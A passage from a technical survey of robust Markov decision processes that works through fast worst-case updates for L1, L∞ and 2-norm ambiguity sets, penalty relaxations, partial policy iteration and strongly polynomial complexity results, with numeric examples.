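The two sides are equal as long as β is no lower than the smallest entry of z.

The function to maximise is concave and piecewise linear in α. Its slope changes only when a next state becomes a donor or when the receiver changes. The lowest-valued next state never becomes a donor, so new donors create at most S − 1 breakpoints. The receiver can change at most S − 1 times, because each new receiver has a lower value than the last. One of these changes has no effect, since moving probability to the highest-valued next state cannot lower the expected value. This leaves at most 2S − 3 breakpoints.

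Action 1 of the previous section has p̄ = (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1), z = (4, 3, 2, 1) and unit weights. With β = 1.76, the first coefficient is 2.6 − 1.76 = 0.84. The worst next state is the receiver at every price, and the problem becomes

$$\max_{\alpha\ge 0}\;0.84\,\alpha-0.2\,[3\alpha-2]_+-0.3\,[2\alpha-2]_+-0.4\,[\alpha-2]_+$$

The slope is 0.84 until the best next state becomes a donor at α = 2/3, and then 0.24. At α = 1, the second-best state also becomes a donor and the slope drops to −0.36. The maximum is therefore at α = 1, where the function equals 0.84 − 0.2 = 0.64. This value is the budget that nature used on action 1 in the equilibrium of the previous section.

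The maximising α also gives the randomised policy. It is the rate at which the required budget grows as β falls, so it equals −1/f, where f is the slope of the response function. The decision maker's probability for each action is proportional to that action's α. For action 2, the same calculation gives α = 2/3 and a budget of 0.16. Action 1 has α = 1, so scaling the two values to sum to 1 gives the optimal policy, (0.6, 0.4).

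### Four steps to the maximum

Ho and colleagues find the maximum in O(S log S) time:

1. *Sort.* Each next state j has a line αz(j) + w(j). The algorithm sorts the lines by slope, steepest first, and where two slopes are equal it keeps only the line with the smaller weight.
2. *Build the lower envelope.* At any price, the receiver is the next state with the lowest line. The algorithm goes through the sorted lines and keeps the candidates on a stack, each with the price at which it takes over from the one beneath. If a new line crosses the top line at or before the price where the top line took over, the top line is redundant. The algorithm removes it and compares the new line with the next one down. Each line enters the stack once and leaves it at most once, so this step takes only O(S) time.
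3. *Add the remaining breakpoints.* For each next state, a binary search over the segments of the envelope finds the price at which donating starts to pay.
4. *Scan.* The algorithm merges the two lists of prices, starts at α = 0 with slope p̄ᵀz − β, and adjusts the slope at each breakpoint. It stops as soon as the slope is no longer positive.

With unit weights, the envelope is a single line and the second step is trivial. The step is needed in the first section's example with unequal weights, where z = (10, 4, 0), p̄ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and w = (1, 1, 3). The lines are 10α + 1, 4α + 1 and the constant 3. The middle state is the receiver up to α = 0.5, after which the credit is high enough to offset the worst state's larger weight and the worst state becomes the receiver. The best state becomes a donor at α = 1/3 and the middle state at α = 1. These three breakpoints are the maximum allowed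 by the bound 2S − 3.

For β = 5, the slope starts at 1.2 and falls to −1.8 at α = 1/3, where the function equals 0.4. This agrees with the earlier result that a budget of 0.4 lowers the expected value to 5.0. For β = 2, the slope stays positive until α = 0.5, and the required budget is 1.6. At α = 0.5, nature takes the probability it had first moved from the best state to the middle one and sends it to the worst state instead, without adding a new donor.

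### The cost of updating all states

A full update needs projections for SA state-action pairs, each taking O(S log S) time, so the update takes O(AS² log S) time. Homotopy with bisection takes O(AS³ log S), and an ordinary MDP update takes O(AS²). Projection saves the factor of S over homotopy only when the weights are all different.

The new bound omits a factor of log(R̄/ε), where ε is the tolerance of the bisection and R̄ is the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. This factor counts the halvings needed to shrink the search interval to the tolerance, and it does not grow with the number of states or actions. With rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10⁻⁶, it is about 27. Including it raises the bound for the problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions from 10⁸ to 2.7 × 10⁹ operations, ignoring constant factors. The homotopy bound of 2.3 × 10¹¹ is still about 85 times higher.

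A program can avoid most of this factor because only the last step, the scan, involves β. It can carry out the first three steps once per action and repeat only the scan at each trial level. It can also avoid the need for a tolerance. In the example, the second term of the function has slope 0, 0.6, 1.2 or 1.6, depending on the price. Subtracting these slopes from the nominal value of 2.6 gives 2.6, 2.0, 1.4 and 1.0, the levels at which the response function of action 1 changes slope. One pass over the prices therefore gives the entire inverse response function. Passing its breakpoints to the exact search of the previous section gives an exact update of all states in O(AS² log SA) time.

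A response function therefore also has at most 2S − 3 sloping pieces, even when all the weights differ, so it can never have all S² pieces allowed by the homotopy bound.

### Intervals and the L∞ ball

Some modellers find it more natural to state a range for each probability than a total budget for all of them. Behzadian, Petrik and Ho (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for L∞-Constrained S-Rectangular Robust MDPs*, trace efficient sa-rectangular methods for such range-based sets to Givan, Leach and Dean (2000). An L∞ ball with budget ξ is a special case in which the range for next state i runs from p̄(i) − ξ to p̄(i) + ξ, cut off at 0 and 1.

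When the intervals are fixed, nature's problem can be solved with little more than a sort. Nature first sets every probability to its lower limit, then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the worst next state and raising each one to its upper limit before moving on. For p̄ = (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1) and ξ = 0.1, the lower limits are (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0), which leaves 0.4 to distribute. The two worst states receive 0.2 each, giving (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2) and an expected value of 2.2.

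This procedure is enough for an sa-rectangular set, where each action's budget is known in advance. For an s-rectangular set, the solver needs the response function at every budget. The L1 homotopy method can list the possible pairs of donor and receiver because a slight increase in the budget changes only two probabilities at a time. This sparsity argument doesn't carry over to an L∞ ball, where each probability has its own allowance and all of them may change at once, as they did in the example.

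Behzadian and colleagues exploited a different structure. As the budget grows, some next states (donors) lose probability at rate 1, others (receivers) gain it at rate 1, and those with no probability left stay at zero. Exactly one state, the trader, changes at whatever rate keeps the total equal to 1. The receivers have the lowest values, followed by the trader, and then the donors and empty states. This pattern changes only when a donor runs out of probability, the trader runs out, or the trader has lost as much as the budget allows and becomes a donor. In the last two cases, the receiver with the highest value becomes the trader.

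In the example, the two best states start as donors and the two worst gain probability. The expected value falls at a rate of 4 until the best state has no probability left at ξ = 0.2, then at a rate of 2 until the second-best has none left at ξ = 0.3, and then at a rate of 1 until all the probability is on the worst state at ξ = 0.9. The third state is the trader throughout, and its probability rises, stays constant, and then falls to zero.

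The response function has at most 3S/2 breakpoints, but updating all S probabilities at each one would take O(S²) time. Behzadian and colleagues found that this simple version is about as slow as a linear programming solver, and sometimes slower. Their fast version records only the trader's probability and the sums of the donors' and receivers' values, and uses a priority queue to find the next donor to run out. This reduces the time to O(S log S) per action. The response functions are again convex and piecewise linear, so the breakpoint search for the shared budget works unchanged. One state takes O(SA log SA) time, and all S states take O(AS² log SA).

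### The weighted 2-norm and divergences

The 2-norm charges for the square of each change, so many small changes use less of the budget than a few large ones. The projection minimises the sum of w(i)²(p(i) − p̄(i))², and its solution has the form

$$p(i)=\Big[\bar p(i)+\frac{\eta-\alpha z(i)}{2\,w(i)^2}\Big]_+$$

The unknowns α and η must make the probabilities sum to 1 and the expected value equal β. For p̄ = (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1), unit weights and β = 1.76, the solution is about (0, 0.147, 0.467, 0.387). The L1 solution for the same β was (0, 0.18, 0.4, 0.42), which leaves the third state's probability unchanged.

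Ho and colleagues solve the two conditions one after the other. For every α, exactly one η makes the probabilities sum to 1. This η is a piecewise linear function of α with at most 2S pieces. The function does not depend on β, so the algorithm computes it once and reuses it throughout the bisection. For each trial level β, the algorithm checks the pieces in turn until the expected value equals β on one of them. Each piece takes O(S) work, a projection takes O(S²), and a full update takes O(AS³). This is S times the work of an ordinary update, but the paper lists no earlier specialised method for the weighted case.

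The same paper treats the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Burg entropy, both φ-divergences, which measure distance through the ratios p(i)/p̄(i). Each projection reduces to maximising a concave function of one variable, which a second bisection does approximately. The running time of the update therefore contains two logarithms that depend on the accuracy, instead of one.

| Ambiguity set and method | One projection | Update of all states |
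|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | none | O(AS²) |
| Weighted L1, homotopy with bisection | none | O(AS³ log S) |
| Weighted L1, projection | O(S log S) | O(AS² log S) |
| L∞, homotopy with bisection | none | O(AS² log SA) |
| Weighted 2-norm, projection | O(S²) | O(AS³) |
| Kullback-Leibler or Burg, projection | O(S log A) | O(AS² log A) |

The entries for projection methods omit the accuracy-dependent logarithms.

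### Robustness as a penalty

The computational work in all these methods comes from requiring nature's choice to be a probability distribution. Without that requirement, nature would only have to stay within an L1 budget of κ. It would put the whole budget on the entry of z with the largest absolute value, which would lower the expected value by κ · max|z|. The inner optimisation would then reduce to subtracting this penalty from the ordinary update.

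*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) develops this idea for s-rectangular balls in any norm. Regularisation means adding such a penalty to an objective, and the MDPs are "twice" regularised because the penalty depends on both the policy and the value function. For uncertain rewards the equivalence requires no relaxation, because rewards, unlike transition probabilities, need not be nonnegative or sum to one. If the rewards of a state's actions can vary within a 2-norm ball of radius ρ, the worst case lowers a policy's expected reward in that state by ρ times the 2-norm of its action probabilities. This norm is 1 for a single action and 1/√A for a uniform mixture of A actions, so the penalty favours randomising.

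For uncertain transitions, a ball without either constraint is a crude substitute. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, restored the condition that probabilities sum to 1 and left out only nonnegativity. Nature's best move is then to shift κ/2 from the best next state to the worst, whether or not the best state has that much to give. For an L1 ball this lowers the expected value by

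$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\big(\max z-\min z\big)$$

The table applies both penalties to p̄ = (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1) and z = (4, 3, 2, 1), with all immediate rewards set to zero so that z = γv.

| Budget | Exact worst case | Sum-to-one constraint only | Neither constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 | −1.4 |
| 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | −2.2 |

The penalty form matches the exact value up to a budget of 0.4, where the best state's probability reaches zero. With a budget of 1.0, the penalty form gives 2.6 − 1.5 = 1.1, while the exact value is 1.4. The figure of 1.1 corresponds to the weights (−0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6), which are not a valid distribution because one is negative. At a budget of 1.2, the penalty form gives 0.8, which is below the worst possible outcome. Both relaxations enlarge nature's set, so they can understate a policy's guaranteed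 value but never overstate it.

The penalty form also simplifies the s-rectangular update. Suppose rewards do not depend on the next state, and let σ be the penalty for spending the whole budget on one action. Nature does best to spend it all on the action that the decision maker takes most often. The best response is to spread the probability evenly over the k best actions, and with nominal values Q₁ ≥ Q₂ ≥ … the update is

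$$\max_{k}\;\frac{1}{k}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}Q_i-\sigma\Big)$$

In the two-action example with κ = 0.8, the nominal values are 2.6 and 2.0 and σ = 1.2. The relaxation gives 1.4 for the first action alone and 1.7 for an equal mixture of both. The exact calculation gave an optimal guarantee of 1.76, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a guarantee of 1.75 for the equal mixture. The relaxation therefore understates the equal mixture's guarantee by 0.05, but choosing that mixture gives a guarantee only 0.01 below the optimum.

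### Speed gained and caution paid

The spread of the value function is the same for every state-action pair, so one pass over v is enough for the whole update. An sa-rectangular update takes O(AS²) time, as in an ordinary MDP, and the s-rectangular version adds only the time to sort each state's actions. Kumar and colleagues timed value iteration on random problems with 10 to 100 states. With L1 balls, it took 1.1 to 1.7 times as long as ordinary value iteration, whereas linear programming took over a thousand times as long. Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy on a 5 × 5 grid in 0.02 seconds, compared with 54.8 seconds when they solved the minimisation problems and 0.008 seconds without robustness.

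Those comparisons flatter the penalty, because its real competitor is now the exact projection. Against that, the penalty saves only logarithmic factors.

The penalty can make the value estimate pessimistic without changing the policy. If every state-action pair has the same budget in an sa-rectangular model, the penalty lowers every state's value by the same amount in each update. This is equivalent to subtracting a constant from all rewards, which does not change which policy is best, so the robust policy is the same as the ordinary one. Derman and colleagues used equal budgets in their grid experiment, so its results are informative about speed but not about how robust policies behave.

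An exact L1 ball can lower the values of two actions by different amounts even when their budgets are equal. Suppose a safe action always leads to a state worth 2, while a gamble leads to a state worth 4 with probability 0.4 and to one worth 1 with probability 0.6. The available next states are again worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, and each action has a budget of 0.4. The exact worst cases are 1.8 for the safe action and 1.6 for the gamble. The penalty subtracts 0.6 from both nominal values, which gives 1.4 and 1.6, so the decision maker gambles. It subtracts too much from the safe action because it assumes that probability can be moved away from the state worth 4, which this action never reaches. The penalty is more useful when budgets differ, because it then discourages the actions with the least reliable estimates.

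The updates may also fail to converge. The contraction argument in the first section relied on nonnegative probabilities, which ensure that raising a value never lowers the update. With the "distribution" (−0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6), raising the value of the best state by 1 lowers the update by 0.3. This can make the updates diverge, as in an example with two states that each lead only to themselves. The reward in each period is 1 in state A and 0 in state B, and the budget is 0 in A and 1 in B. Nature cannot make B any worse, so the exact values are 10 and 0 for γ = 0.9. Under the penalty form, each update multiplies the gap between the two values by 1.35 and adds 1, and the value of B falls without limit.

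Conditions on the budget rule out such cases, but they are restrictive. For the 2-norm, Derman and colleagues require a radius below (1 − γ)/(γ√S), which is about 0.0003 for 1,000 states and γ = 0.99. For an L1 ball, the factor √S disappears and the limit is about 0.01. They also require the radius to stay below a second quantity, which they do not interpret. This quantity equals the smallest nominal transition probability from the state, so a single impossible transition forces the radius to zero.

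Kumar and colleagues likewise assume a budget small enough to keep every probability valid. In a large state space, most actions cannot reach the best state, so no positive budget is small enough. They therefore forbid nature from using transitions with zero nominal probability, so that the penalty depends only on the next states an action can reach. This fixes the example with states A and B, but it also changes the ambiguity set, because nature can no longer introduce a transition that is missing from the data. Even then, the penalty is exact only when κ/2 is at most the probability of the best reachable state.

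Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023) build a policy gradient method on the penalty form in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*. They concede that this form admits "absurd models" and can make policies needlessly conservative, but defend it for model-free learning, in which an algorithm learns from sampled transitions without estimating p̄. An exact projection can't be used there because it needs p̄. When the nominal model is already in memory, the exact L1 update takes little more computation and avoids these problems.

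## Partial policy iteration and the number of updates

Even with fast updates, a solver can be slow if it has to repeat them many times. With γ = 0.995, value iteration can take about 1,380 robust Bellman updates to reduce the error by a factor of 1,000. In the problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions, one update with separate L1 budgets takes about 10⁸ operations, ignoring constant factors, for a total of about 1.4 × 10¹¹.

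Value iteration is this slow on some problems. If every action earns a reward of 1 in every state, all states are worth 1/(1 − γ) = 200. When value iteration starts from zero, each update removes exactly 0.5 percent of the remaining error, even though every policy is optimal. In less extreme cases, the best actions often become clear long before the values converge, and the later updates repeat the same comparisons between actions. Policy iteration makes these comparisons less often because it separates choosing actions from calculating values.

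### Policy iteration in an ordinary MDP

Policy iteration alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it. The evaluation step computes the policy's value function, and the improvement step uses those values for the next states to pick the best action in each state. No policy is worse than its predecessor, and there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so the method eventually reaches a policy that it cannot improve, which is therefore optimal.

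With the policy and the transition probabilities fixed, the values solve a system of S linear equations. Solving it exactly takes on the order of S³ operations, or 10⁹ for 1,000 states, about as many as 100 ordinary updates. Modified policy iteration instead approximates the values by applying the fixed policy's update several times. For a deterministic policy, each of these sweeps takes 10⁶ operations, a tenth of an ordinary update, because it computes the value of only one action per state.

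Grand-Clément proves that the error of policy iteration after t rounds is at most γᵗ times the initial error. Value iteration has the same guarantee, but policy iteration usually needs far fewer rounds when γ is close to 1.

### How robust versions can fail

In a robust MDP, evaluating a policy is itself an optimisation problem. The worst-case transition probabilities depend on the values of the next states, which in turn depend on those probabilities. A tempting shortcut is to compute the worst-case probabilities for the current policy, hold them fixed, and improve the policy with an ordinary Bellman update.

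The two actions from the section on shared budgets show how the method can alternate between actions forever. Suppose each action has its own budget of 0.8. Action 1 has a nominal value of 2.6 and a worst-case value of 1.6, while action 2 has a nominal value of 2.0 and a worst-case value of 1.2. If the current policy takes action 1, nature lowers its value to 1.6 and leaves action 2 at 2.0, so the ordinary update switches to action 2. Nature then lowers action 2 to 1.2 and leaves action 1 at 2.6, so the next update switches back. A robust Bellman update would compare the worst-case values, 1.6 and 1.2, and stay with action 1.

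As Ho and colleagues (2020) report, Condon (1993) showed that several natural variants of robust policy iteration loop forever on some inputs. Improving the policy against the whole ambiguity set prevents the cycle in the example, but approximate evaluation is still risky because the decision maker's steps raise the values and nature's steps lower them, so an error in one can undo the progress of the other. Satia and Lave (1973), who wrote the first paper on robust MDPs, and White and Eldeib (1994) proposed robust forms of modified policy iteration, but Kaufman and Schaefer (2013) later questioned the convergence guarantees of both methods.

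### The algorithm

Partial policy iteration (PPI) uses the robust Bellman update only to improve the policy. It evaluates each policy approximately, to a tolerance that shrinks from round to round. The user chooses a starting value function v₀, a first tolerance ε₁ and a final accuracy δ. Round k then consists of four steps, in which ‖·‖ denotes the largest absolute entry of a vector:

1. *Improve.* Apply the robust Bellman update 𝔏 to vₖ₋₁, and let πₖ be the policy that attains the maxima.
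2. *Evaluate.* Find an approximate worst-case value function vₖ for πₖ that satisfies ‖𝔏πₖvₖ − vₖ‖ ≤ (1 − γ)εₖ.
3. *Test.* Apply 𝔏 to vₖ. If ‖𝔏vₖ − vₖ‖ < (1 − γ)δ/2, stop and return the policy that attains the maxima in this update.
4. *Tighten.* Otherwise, choose a smaller tolerance εₖ₊₁ and start the next round.

The residual is the difference between a value function and its update. By the same error bounds as in value iteration, the condition in step 2 ensures that vₖ is within εₖ of the policy's true worst-case values, and the condition in step 3 ensures that the returned policy is within δ of the optimum. The test in step 3 requires no extra update because the next round's improvement step needs 𝔏vₖ anyway.

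A two-state example illustrates the algorithm. In state s, both actions nominally keep the process in s, with a reward of 1 for action 1 and 2 for action 2. The other state is a dead end where all rewards are zero. The discount factor is 0.5, and the two actions share an L1 budget of 1. Nature uses this budget to move probability from s to the dead end. If s is worth v, staying there is worth 1 + v/2 under action 1 and 2 + v/2 under action 2. The decision maker follows the slope rule for shared budgets and takes each action with a probability inversely proportional to the value of staying in s under that action.

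Without robustness, always taking action 2 is optimal and s is worth 4, so v₀ = 4 is a natural start. The first improvement step gives the actions probabilities of 4/7 and 3/7 and lowers the estimate to 2.571. With ε₁ = 0.1, evaluation continues until the next robust policy update would change the estimate by at most 0.05. The estimate falls to 2.010, 1.790 and then 1.703. The next update would change it by only 0.034, so evaluation stops with v₁ = 1.703. The policy's true worst-case value is 1.647, which is within ε₁ of v₁.

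Applying the robust Bellman update to v₁ changes the estimate by 0.019 and gives probabilities of about 0.606 and 0.394. The change is below the threshold of 0.025 for δ = 0.1, so the algorithm stops. The new policy guarantees 1.6711, and the optimum is 1.6716. PPI uses two robust Bellman updates and four robust policy updates, while value iteration from the same start needs six robust Bellman updates to pass the same test.

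A more precise evaluation would not have helped here. If the algorithm had computed the first policy's value exactly, the next policy would have guaranteed 1.6699, slightly less than the policy it found from the rough estimate. Exact evaluation did worse here by coincidence, but the algorithm often doesn't need the exact value of a policy that the next step will replace.

### Evaluation as nature's own MDP

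Once the policy π is fixed, nature is the only decision maker left. Ho and colleagues therefore write the evaluation step as an ordinary MDP, the robust policy evaluation MDP. It has the same states and discount factor as the original problem. In state s, an action of nature is a complete choice of distributions (p₁, …, p_A) from the ambiguity set 𝒫ₛ. The resulting transition probabilities and reward are

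$$\bar p_s=\sum_a \pi_{sa}\,p_a,\qquad \bar r_s=-\sum_a \pi_{sa}\,p_a^{\top}r_{sa}$$

The minus sign turns nature's minimisation into the maximisation of an ordinary MDP, so the optimal value function of this MDP is −v_π. For an sa-rectangular set, nature can choose any combination of distributions in state s, one from 𝒫ₛₐ for each action a.

Nature has infinitely many actions, but it has an optimal stationary policy because the ambiguity sets are closed and bounded and the rewards vary continuously with the distributions. The construction requires rectangularity, since an ordinary policy can choose an action in each state independently of its choices in other states. Grand-Clément calls the construction the adversarial MDP and traces it to Shapley's 1953 work on stochastic games, which are MDPs with two players. If one player's strategy is fixed, the other faces an MDP.

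Any method for ordinary MDPs can therefore evaluate the policy. Value iteration repeats the robust policy update, as in the example. Policy iteration for nature holds nature's distributions fixed, solves the linear equations for the resulting values, and then lets nature choose again. Modified policy iteration replaces the linear equations with several plain sweeps, in which neither player optimises. The table gives the work for 1,000 states and 10 actions with separate L1 budgets and a deterministic policy, again ignoring constant factors.

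| Operation | Decision maker | Nature | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Bellman update | optimises | optimises | 10⁸ |
| Robust policy update | fixed | optimises | 10⁷ |
| Plain sweep | fixed | fixed | 10⁶ |

If PPI takes 10 rounds, each with 10 robust policy updates and 1,000 plain sweeps, the total is 1.2 × 10¹⁰ operations. That is less than a tenth of what value iteration needs to reduce the error a thousandfold at γ = 0.995. Most of this work is matrix-vector multiplication, which computers do very efficiently.

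When the actions share a budget, the policy may randomise over all of them and nature has to consider each one, so a robust policy update takes roughly as much work as a robust Bellman update. PPI can still save time, but it does so by replacing most of the updates with plain sweeps.

### Why the tolerance must shrink

Ho and colleagues prove that PPI converges at the rate γ if the tolerances shrink faster than γ. More precisely, if εₖ₊₁ ≤ γᶜεₖ in every round for some constant c above 1, then

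$$\lVert v^{\star}-v_{\pi_{k+1}}\rVert\le\gamma^{k}\left(\lVert v^{\star}-v_{\pi_1}\rVert+\frac{2\varepsilon_1}{(1-\gamma^{c-1})(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

where v* is the optimal robust value function and v_π the exact worst-case value function of π.

The proof has to allow for policies that get worse. Suppose the current policy leads to a state worth 10.1, while another action leads to a state worth 10.0. If the tolerance is 0.1, the evaluation may return 10.0 for the first state and 10.1 for the second, and the improvement step then switches to the worse action. Each estimate can be off by εₖ, so a single wrong choice loses at most 2γεₖ. The policy may repeat the mistake in every period, which gives the bound

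$$v_{\pi_{k+1}}\ge v_{\pi_k}-\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon_k}{1-\gamma}$$

Next, the proof compares the new policy with the optimum. With exact evaluation, each round would reduce the distance to the optimum by at least a factor γ. The evaluation error adds the same term as before:

$$\lVert v^{\star}-v_{\pi_{k+1}}\rVert\le\gamma\,\lVert v^{\star}-v_{\pi_k}\rVert+\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon_k}{1-\gamma}$$

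Applying this inequality repeatedly leaves a sum of evaluation errors, each multiplied by γ once for every round since it occurred. If the tolerance stayed at ε, the bound would never fall below 2γε/(1 − γ)², which is almost 80,000ε for γ = 0.995. When the tolerances shrink faster than γ, the errors form a geometric series whose sum gives the theorem.

The condition is easy to meet. For γ = 0.995 and c = 2, the tolerance needs to fall by only 1 percent per round, but at that rate the second term in the brackets is 80,000ε₁. Halving the tolerance each round reduces that term to about 800ε₁ but requires more work in each evaluation.

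The usual proofs for modified policy iteration avoid such error terms by keeping every estimate below the optimal values and showing that the estimates rise. This fails in a robust MDP because a partial evaluation may stop before nature has lowered the values far enough. In the two-state example, the estimate of 1.703 was above both the policy's own value and the optimum of 1.6716.

PPI and value iteration have the same guaranteed rate, and a round of PPI takes more work than one robust Bellman update, so the theorem alone does not show that PPI is faster. PPI is faster only if it needs far fewer rounds than the bound allows, which has to be tested experimentally.

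### Related ways to save work

Kaufman and Schaefer's robust modified policy iteration (2013) is the method most similar to PPI. It evaluates each policy with a fixed number of robust policy updates, whereas PPI uses a shrinking tolerance. It also converges, and the proof starts from values above the optimum and shows that they decrease. But the proof works only if the evaluation uses value iteration, so the method can't use plain sweeps, which take less computation. The method applies only to sa-rectangular sets, and Ho and colleagues know of no convergence rate for it comparable to PPI's.

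Exact robust policy iteration sets every tolerance to zero. In Iyengar's 2005 version, each evaluation solves one large linear program covering all states, which limits the method to small problems. Ho and colleagues knew of it only for sa-rectangular sets, but Grand-Clément proves that it also converges at the rate γ for convex s-rectangular sets.

First-order methods reduce the work within each update. The max-min problem in each state is a small game, and the solver can move both players' strategies a small step at a time along their gradients instead of computing the best ones. Grand-Clément and Kroer developed this approach for robust MDPs in 2021. It does not depend on the structure of a norm ball, so it is useful for sets without a fast exact update. It saves little time for L1 balls, because even one gradient step needs the expected value of every action. Computing these values takes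 O(AS²) operations over all states, and the exact projection update is slower only by logarithmic factors.

### Exact solutions in strongly polynomial time

All these error bounds concern approximate solutions. An exact solution can take much longer, because the number of updates may depend on how many digits the data have. If the values of two actions differ by 10⁻³⁰, value iteration may have to run until its error is about that small before it reliably picks the better one. A strongly polynomial algorithm uses a number of arithmetic operations at most polynomial in the dimensions of the problem, here S and A, however many digits the data have. The numbers it computes must also have length polynomial in the length of the input.

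Ye (2011) found the first strongly polynomial algorithm for ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor, and Hansen and colleagues (2013) extended the result to stochastic games. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) proves that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for sa-rectangular robust MDPs with L1 or L∞ balls, again for a fixed discount factor. The proof treats the decision maker's policy iteration and nature's separately.

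For the decision maker, the number of rounds is at most of the order

$$SA\,\frac{\log(1-\gamma)}{\log\gamma}$$

This bound holds for any closed and bounded sa-rectangular set, provided that each evaluation is exact. The proof defines the loss of action a in state s as the amount by which the guaranteed value falls if the decision maker takes a once and acts optimally afterwards. A policy that takes a in s falls short of the optimal value there by at least this loss. No policy falls short in any state by more than the largest loss among the actions it takes, divided by 1 − γ.

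If a policy is not optimal, then in the state where its action has the largest loss, that loss is at least 1 − γ times the policy's distance from the optimum. For γ = 0.9, 22 more rounds reduce the distance to less than a tenth of what it was. A policy that still took the same action in that state would be further from the optimum than this, so no policy from then on takes it there. Every 22 rounds therefore eliminate at least one of the SA state-action pairs, until the policy is optimal. For γ = 0.995, each elimination takes up to 1,058 rounds.

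Nature's side is harder because nature has infinitely many choices. A best distribution always lies at a corner of the ambiguity set, but the set can have far too many corners to eliminate one by one. For example, if the nominal distribution is uniform over 100 next states and the L1 budget is 0.5, nature can move all the probability from any 25 states to any one of the others, which gives more than 10²³ corners.

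Asadi and colleagues track cumulative probabilities instead of corners. They rank the next states from worst to best by optimal value. With an unweighted L1 or L∞ ball, nature's best distribution simultaneously maximizes the probability of the worst state, of the two worst, of the three worst, and so on. Any other distribution falls short at one or more ranks. Multiplying the shortfall at each rank by the difference in value between the state at that rank and the next measures how far nature is from its optimum.

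An argument like the one for the decision maker then shows that the shortfall with the largest measure halves within a number of rounds that depends only on γ and S. It cannot halve indefinitely. Nature's distributions consist of nominal probabilities raised or lowered by fixed amounts, apart from entries of 0 or 1 and one leftover entry, so each shortfall is a sum of O(S) given numbers with small integer coefficients. Such sums have only O(S log S) different orders of magnitude. With at most S² combinations of state and rank, nature's policy iteration needs

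$$O\left(S^{3}\log S\;\frac{\log\frac{1-\gamma}{S}}{\log\gamma}\right)$$

rounds, or O(S³ log² S) if γ is fixed. This was the first polynomial bound of its kind for L1 balls, and it improved an earlier 2026 bound for L∞ balls by a factor of S.

The restriction to a fixed discount factor matters because, if γ is part of the input, the decision maker's bound is exponential in the number of digits of γ. For example, γ = 1 − 10⁻⁹ has only nine decimals, but the fraction in the bound is then about 2 × 10¹⁰.

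### Iteration counts in experiments

For 1,000 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.995, the bound on the decision maker's rounds alone is about 10⁷. Asadi and colleagues ran policy iteration in exact rational arithmetic on five families of problems with up to 256 states: grid navigation, inventory management, machine replacement, random MDPs, and a chain that they designed to make the method slow. All the counts of rounds were several orders of magnitude below the theoretical bounds. On the first four families, the counts grew very slowly with the number of states and stayed in the low double digits. On the chain, the decision maker's rounds increased in proportion to the number of states.

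The main results use γ = 0.5, so they are weak evidence about long planning horizons. At that discount factor, value iteration reduces the error a thousandfold in only 10 updates. The reported trends are similar for the other discount factors tested, but the theoretical bounds grow as γ approaches 1.

The chain shows that the number of updates is not guaranteed to be low, but this matters mainly when an exact solution is needed. At γ = 0.5, the error after 30 rounds is less than a billionth of the initial error, so a user who accepts an approximation can stop long before the last action is correct.

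### Other norms, weights and shared budgets

Exact solution is harder for an Lₚ ball when p is an integer above 1, as in the 2-norm, because the worst-case values involve roots. For example, suppose the distribution is (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1), the values are (4, 3, 2, 1), and nature can change the distribution by at most 0.1 in the 2-norm. In the worst case, the expected value falls from 2.6 by 0.1 × √5, or about 0.22. If a state leads to several such states, its value contains a sum of different square roots.

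Asadi and colleagues use this to show that the exact problem is at least as hard as the root-sum problem, which asks whether a sum of pth roots of given integers reaches a given integer threshold. The complexity of the square-root case has been open since 1976. That case can be solved with polynomial memory, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known, and nobody has shown that it belongs to NP. The hardness result holds even when the decision maker has no choices and only nature optimises. It concerns exact comparisons with a threshold, so the projection method for the 2-norm can still compute values to any practical accuracy.

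The strongly polynomial theorem for L1 balls covers only unweighted balls with a separate budget for each action. With weights, the proof's step that ranks the next states fails. In the first section's example with weights (1, 1, 3) and a budget of 0.4, nature's optimal choice moves probability from the best state to the middle one and leaves the worst state's probability at 0.2. Nature could instead move 0.1 from the best state to the worst, which would raise the worst state's probability to 0.3. Nature's optimal distribution therefore does not put as much probability on the worst state as the ball allows, so the shortfall at that rank can be negative.

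Robust policy iteration with a fixed γ also solves problems with sa-rectangular weighted L1 sets exactly in polynomial time. Pérez proved the polynomial bound for any sa-rectangular set described by linear inequalities, and a weighted L1 ball can be described this way if auxiliary variables stand for the absolute changes in probability, as in the linear program of the first section. The bound is not strongly polynomial, because each evaluation solves a linear program, and linear programming has no known strongly polynomial algorithm.

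With a shared budget, an exact solution may not even be a fraction. In the two-state example, nature has to lower both actions to the optimal value x of state s, using its whole budget of 1:

$$2\left(1-\frac{x}{1+x/2}\right)+2\left(1-\frac{x}{2+x/2}\right)=1$$

This simplifies to 5x² + 6x − 24 = 0, so x = (√129 − 3)/5, which is irrational even though all the data are simple fractions. Finitely many additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions of fractions cannot produce an irrational number, so no strongly polynomial algorithm can return the exact value for the shared-budget model. An algorithm can still decide whether the value exceeds a given threshold, a problem that Pérez places in PSPACE. In this example, exact policy iteration started from v₀ = 4 would keep improving the policy forever, whereas PPI stops once the residual is small enough for the requested accuracy.

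## Measured running times

The operation counts so far ignore constant factors, which at practical sizes can matter as much as a logarithmic factor. Timings include these constants but also depend on the machine and the code quality, and comparisons depend on which competing solvers are chosen. The time for one robust Bellman update is a separate measurement from the time for a full solve, which also depends on how many updates the method needs.

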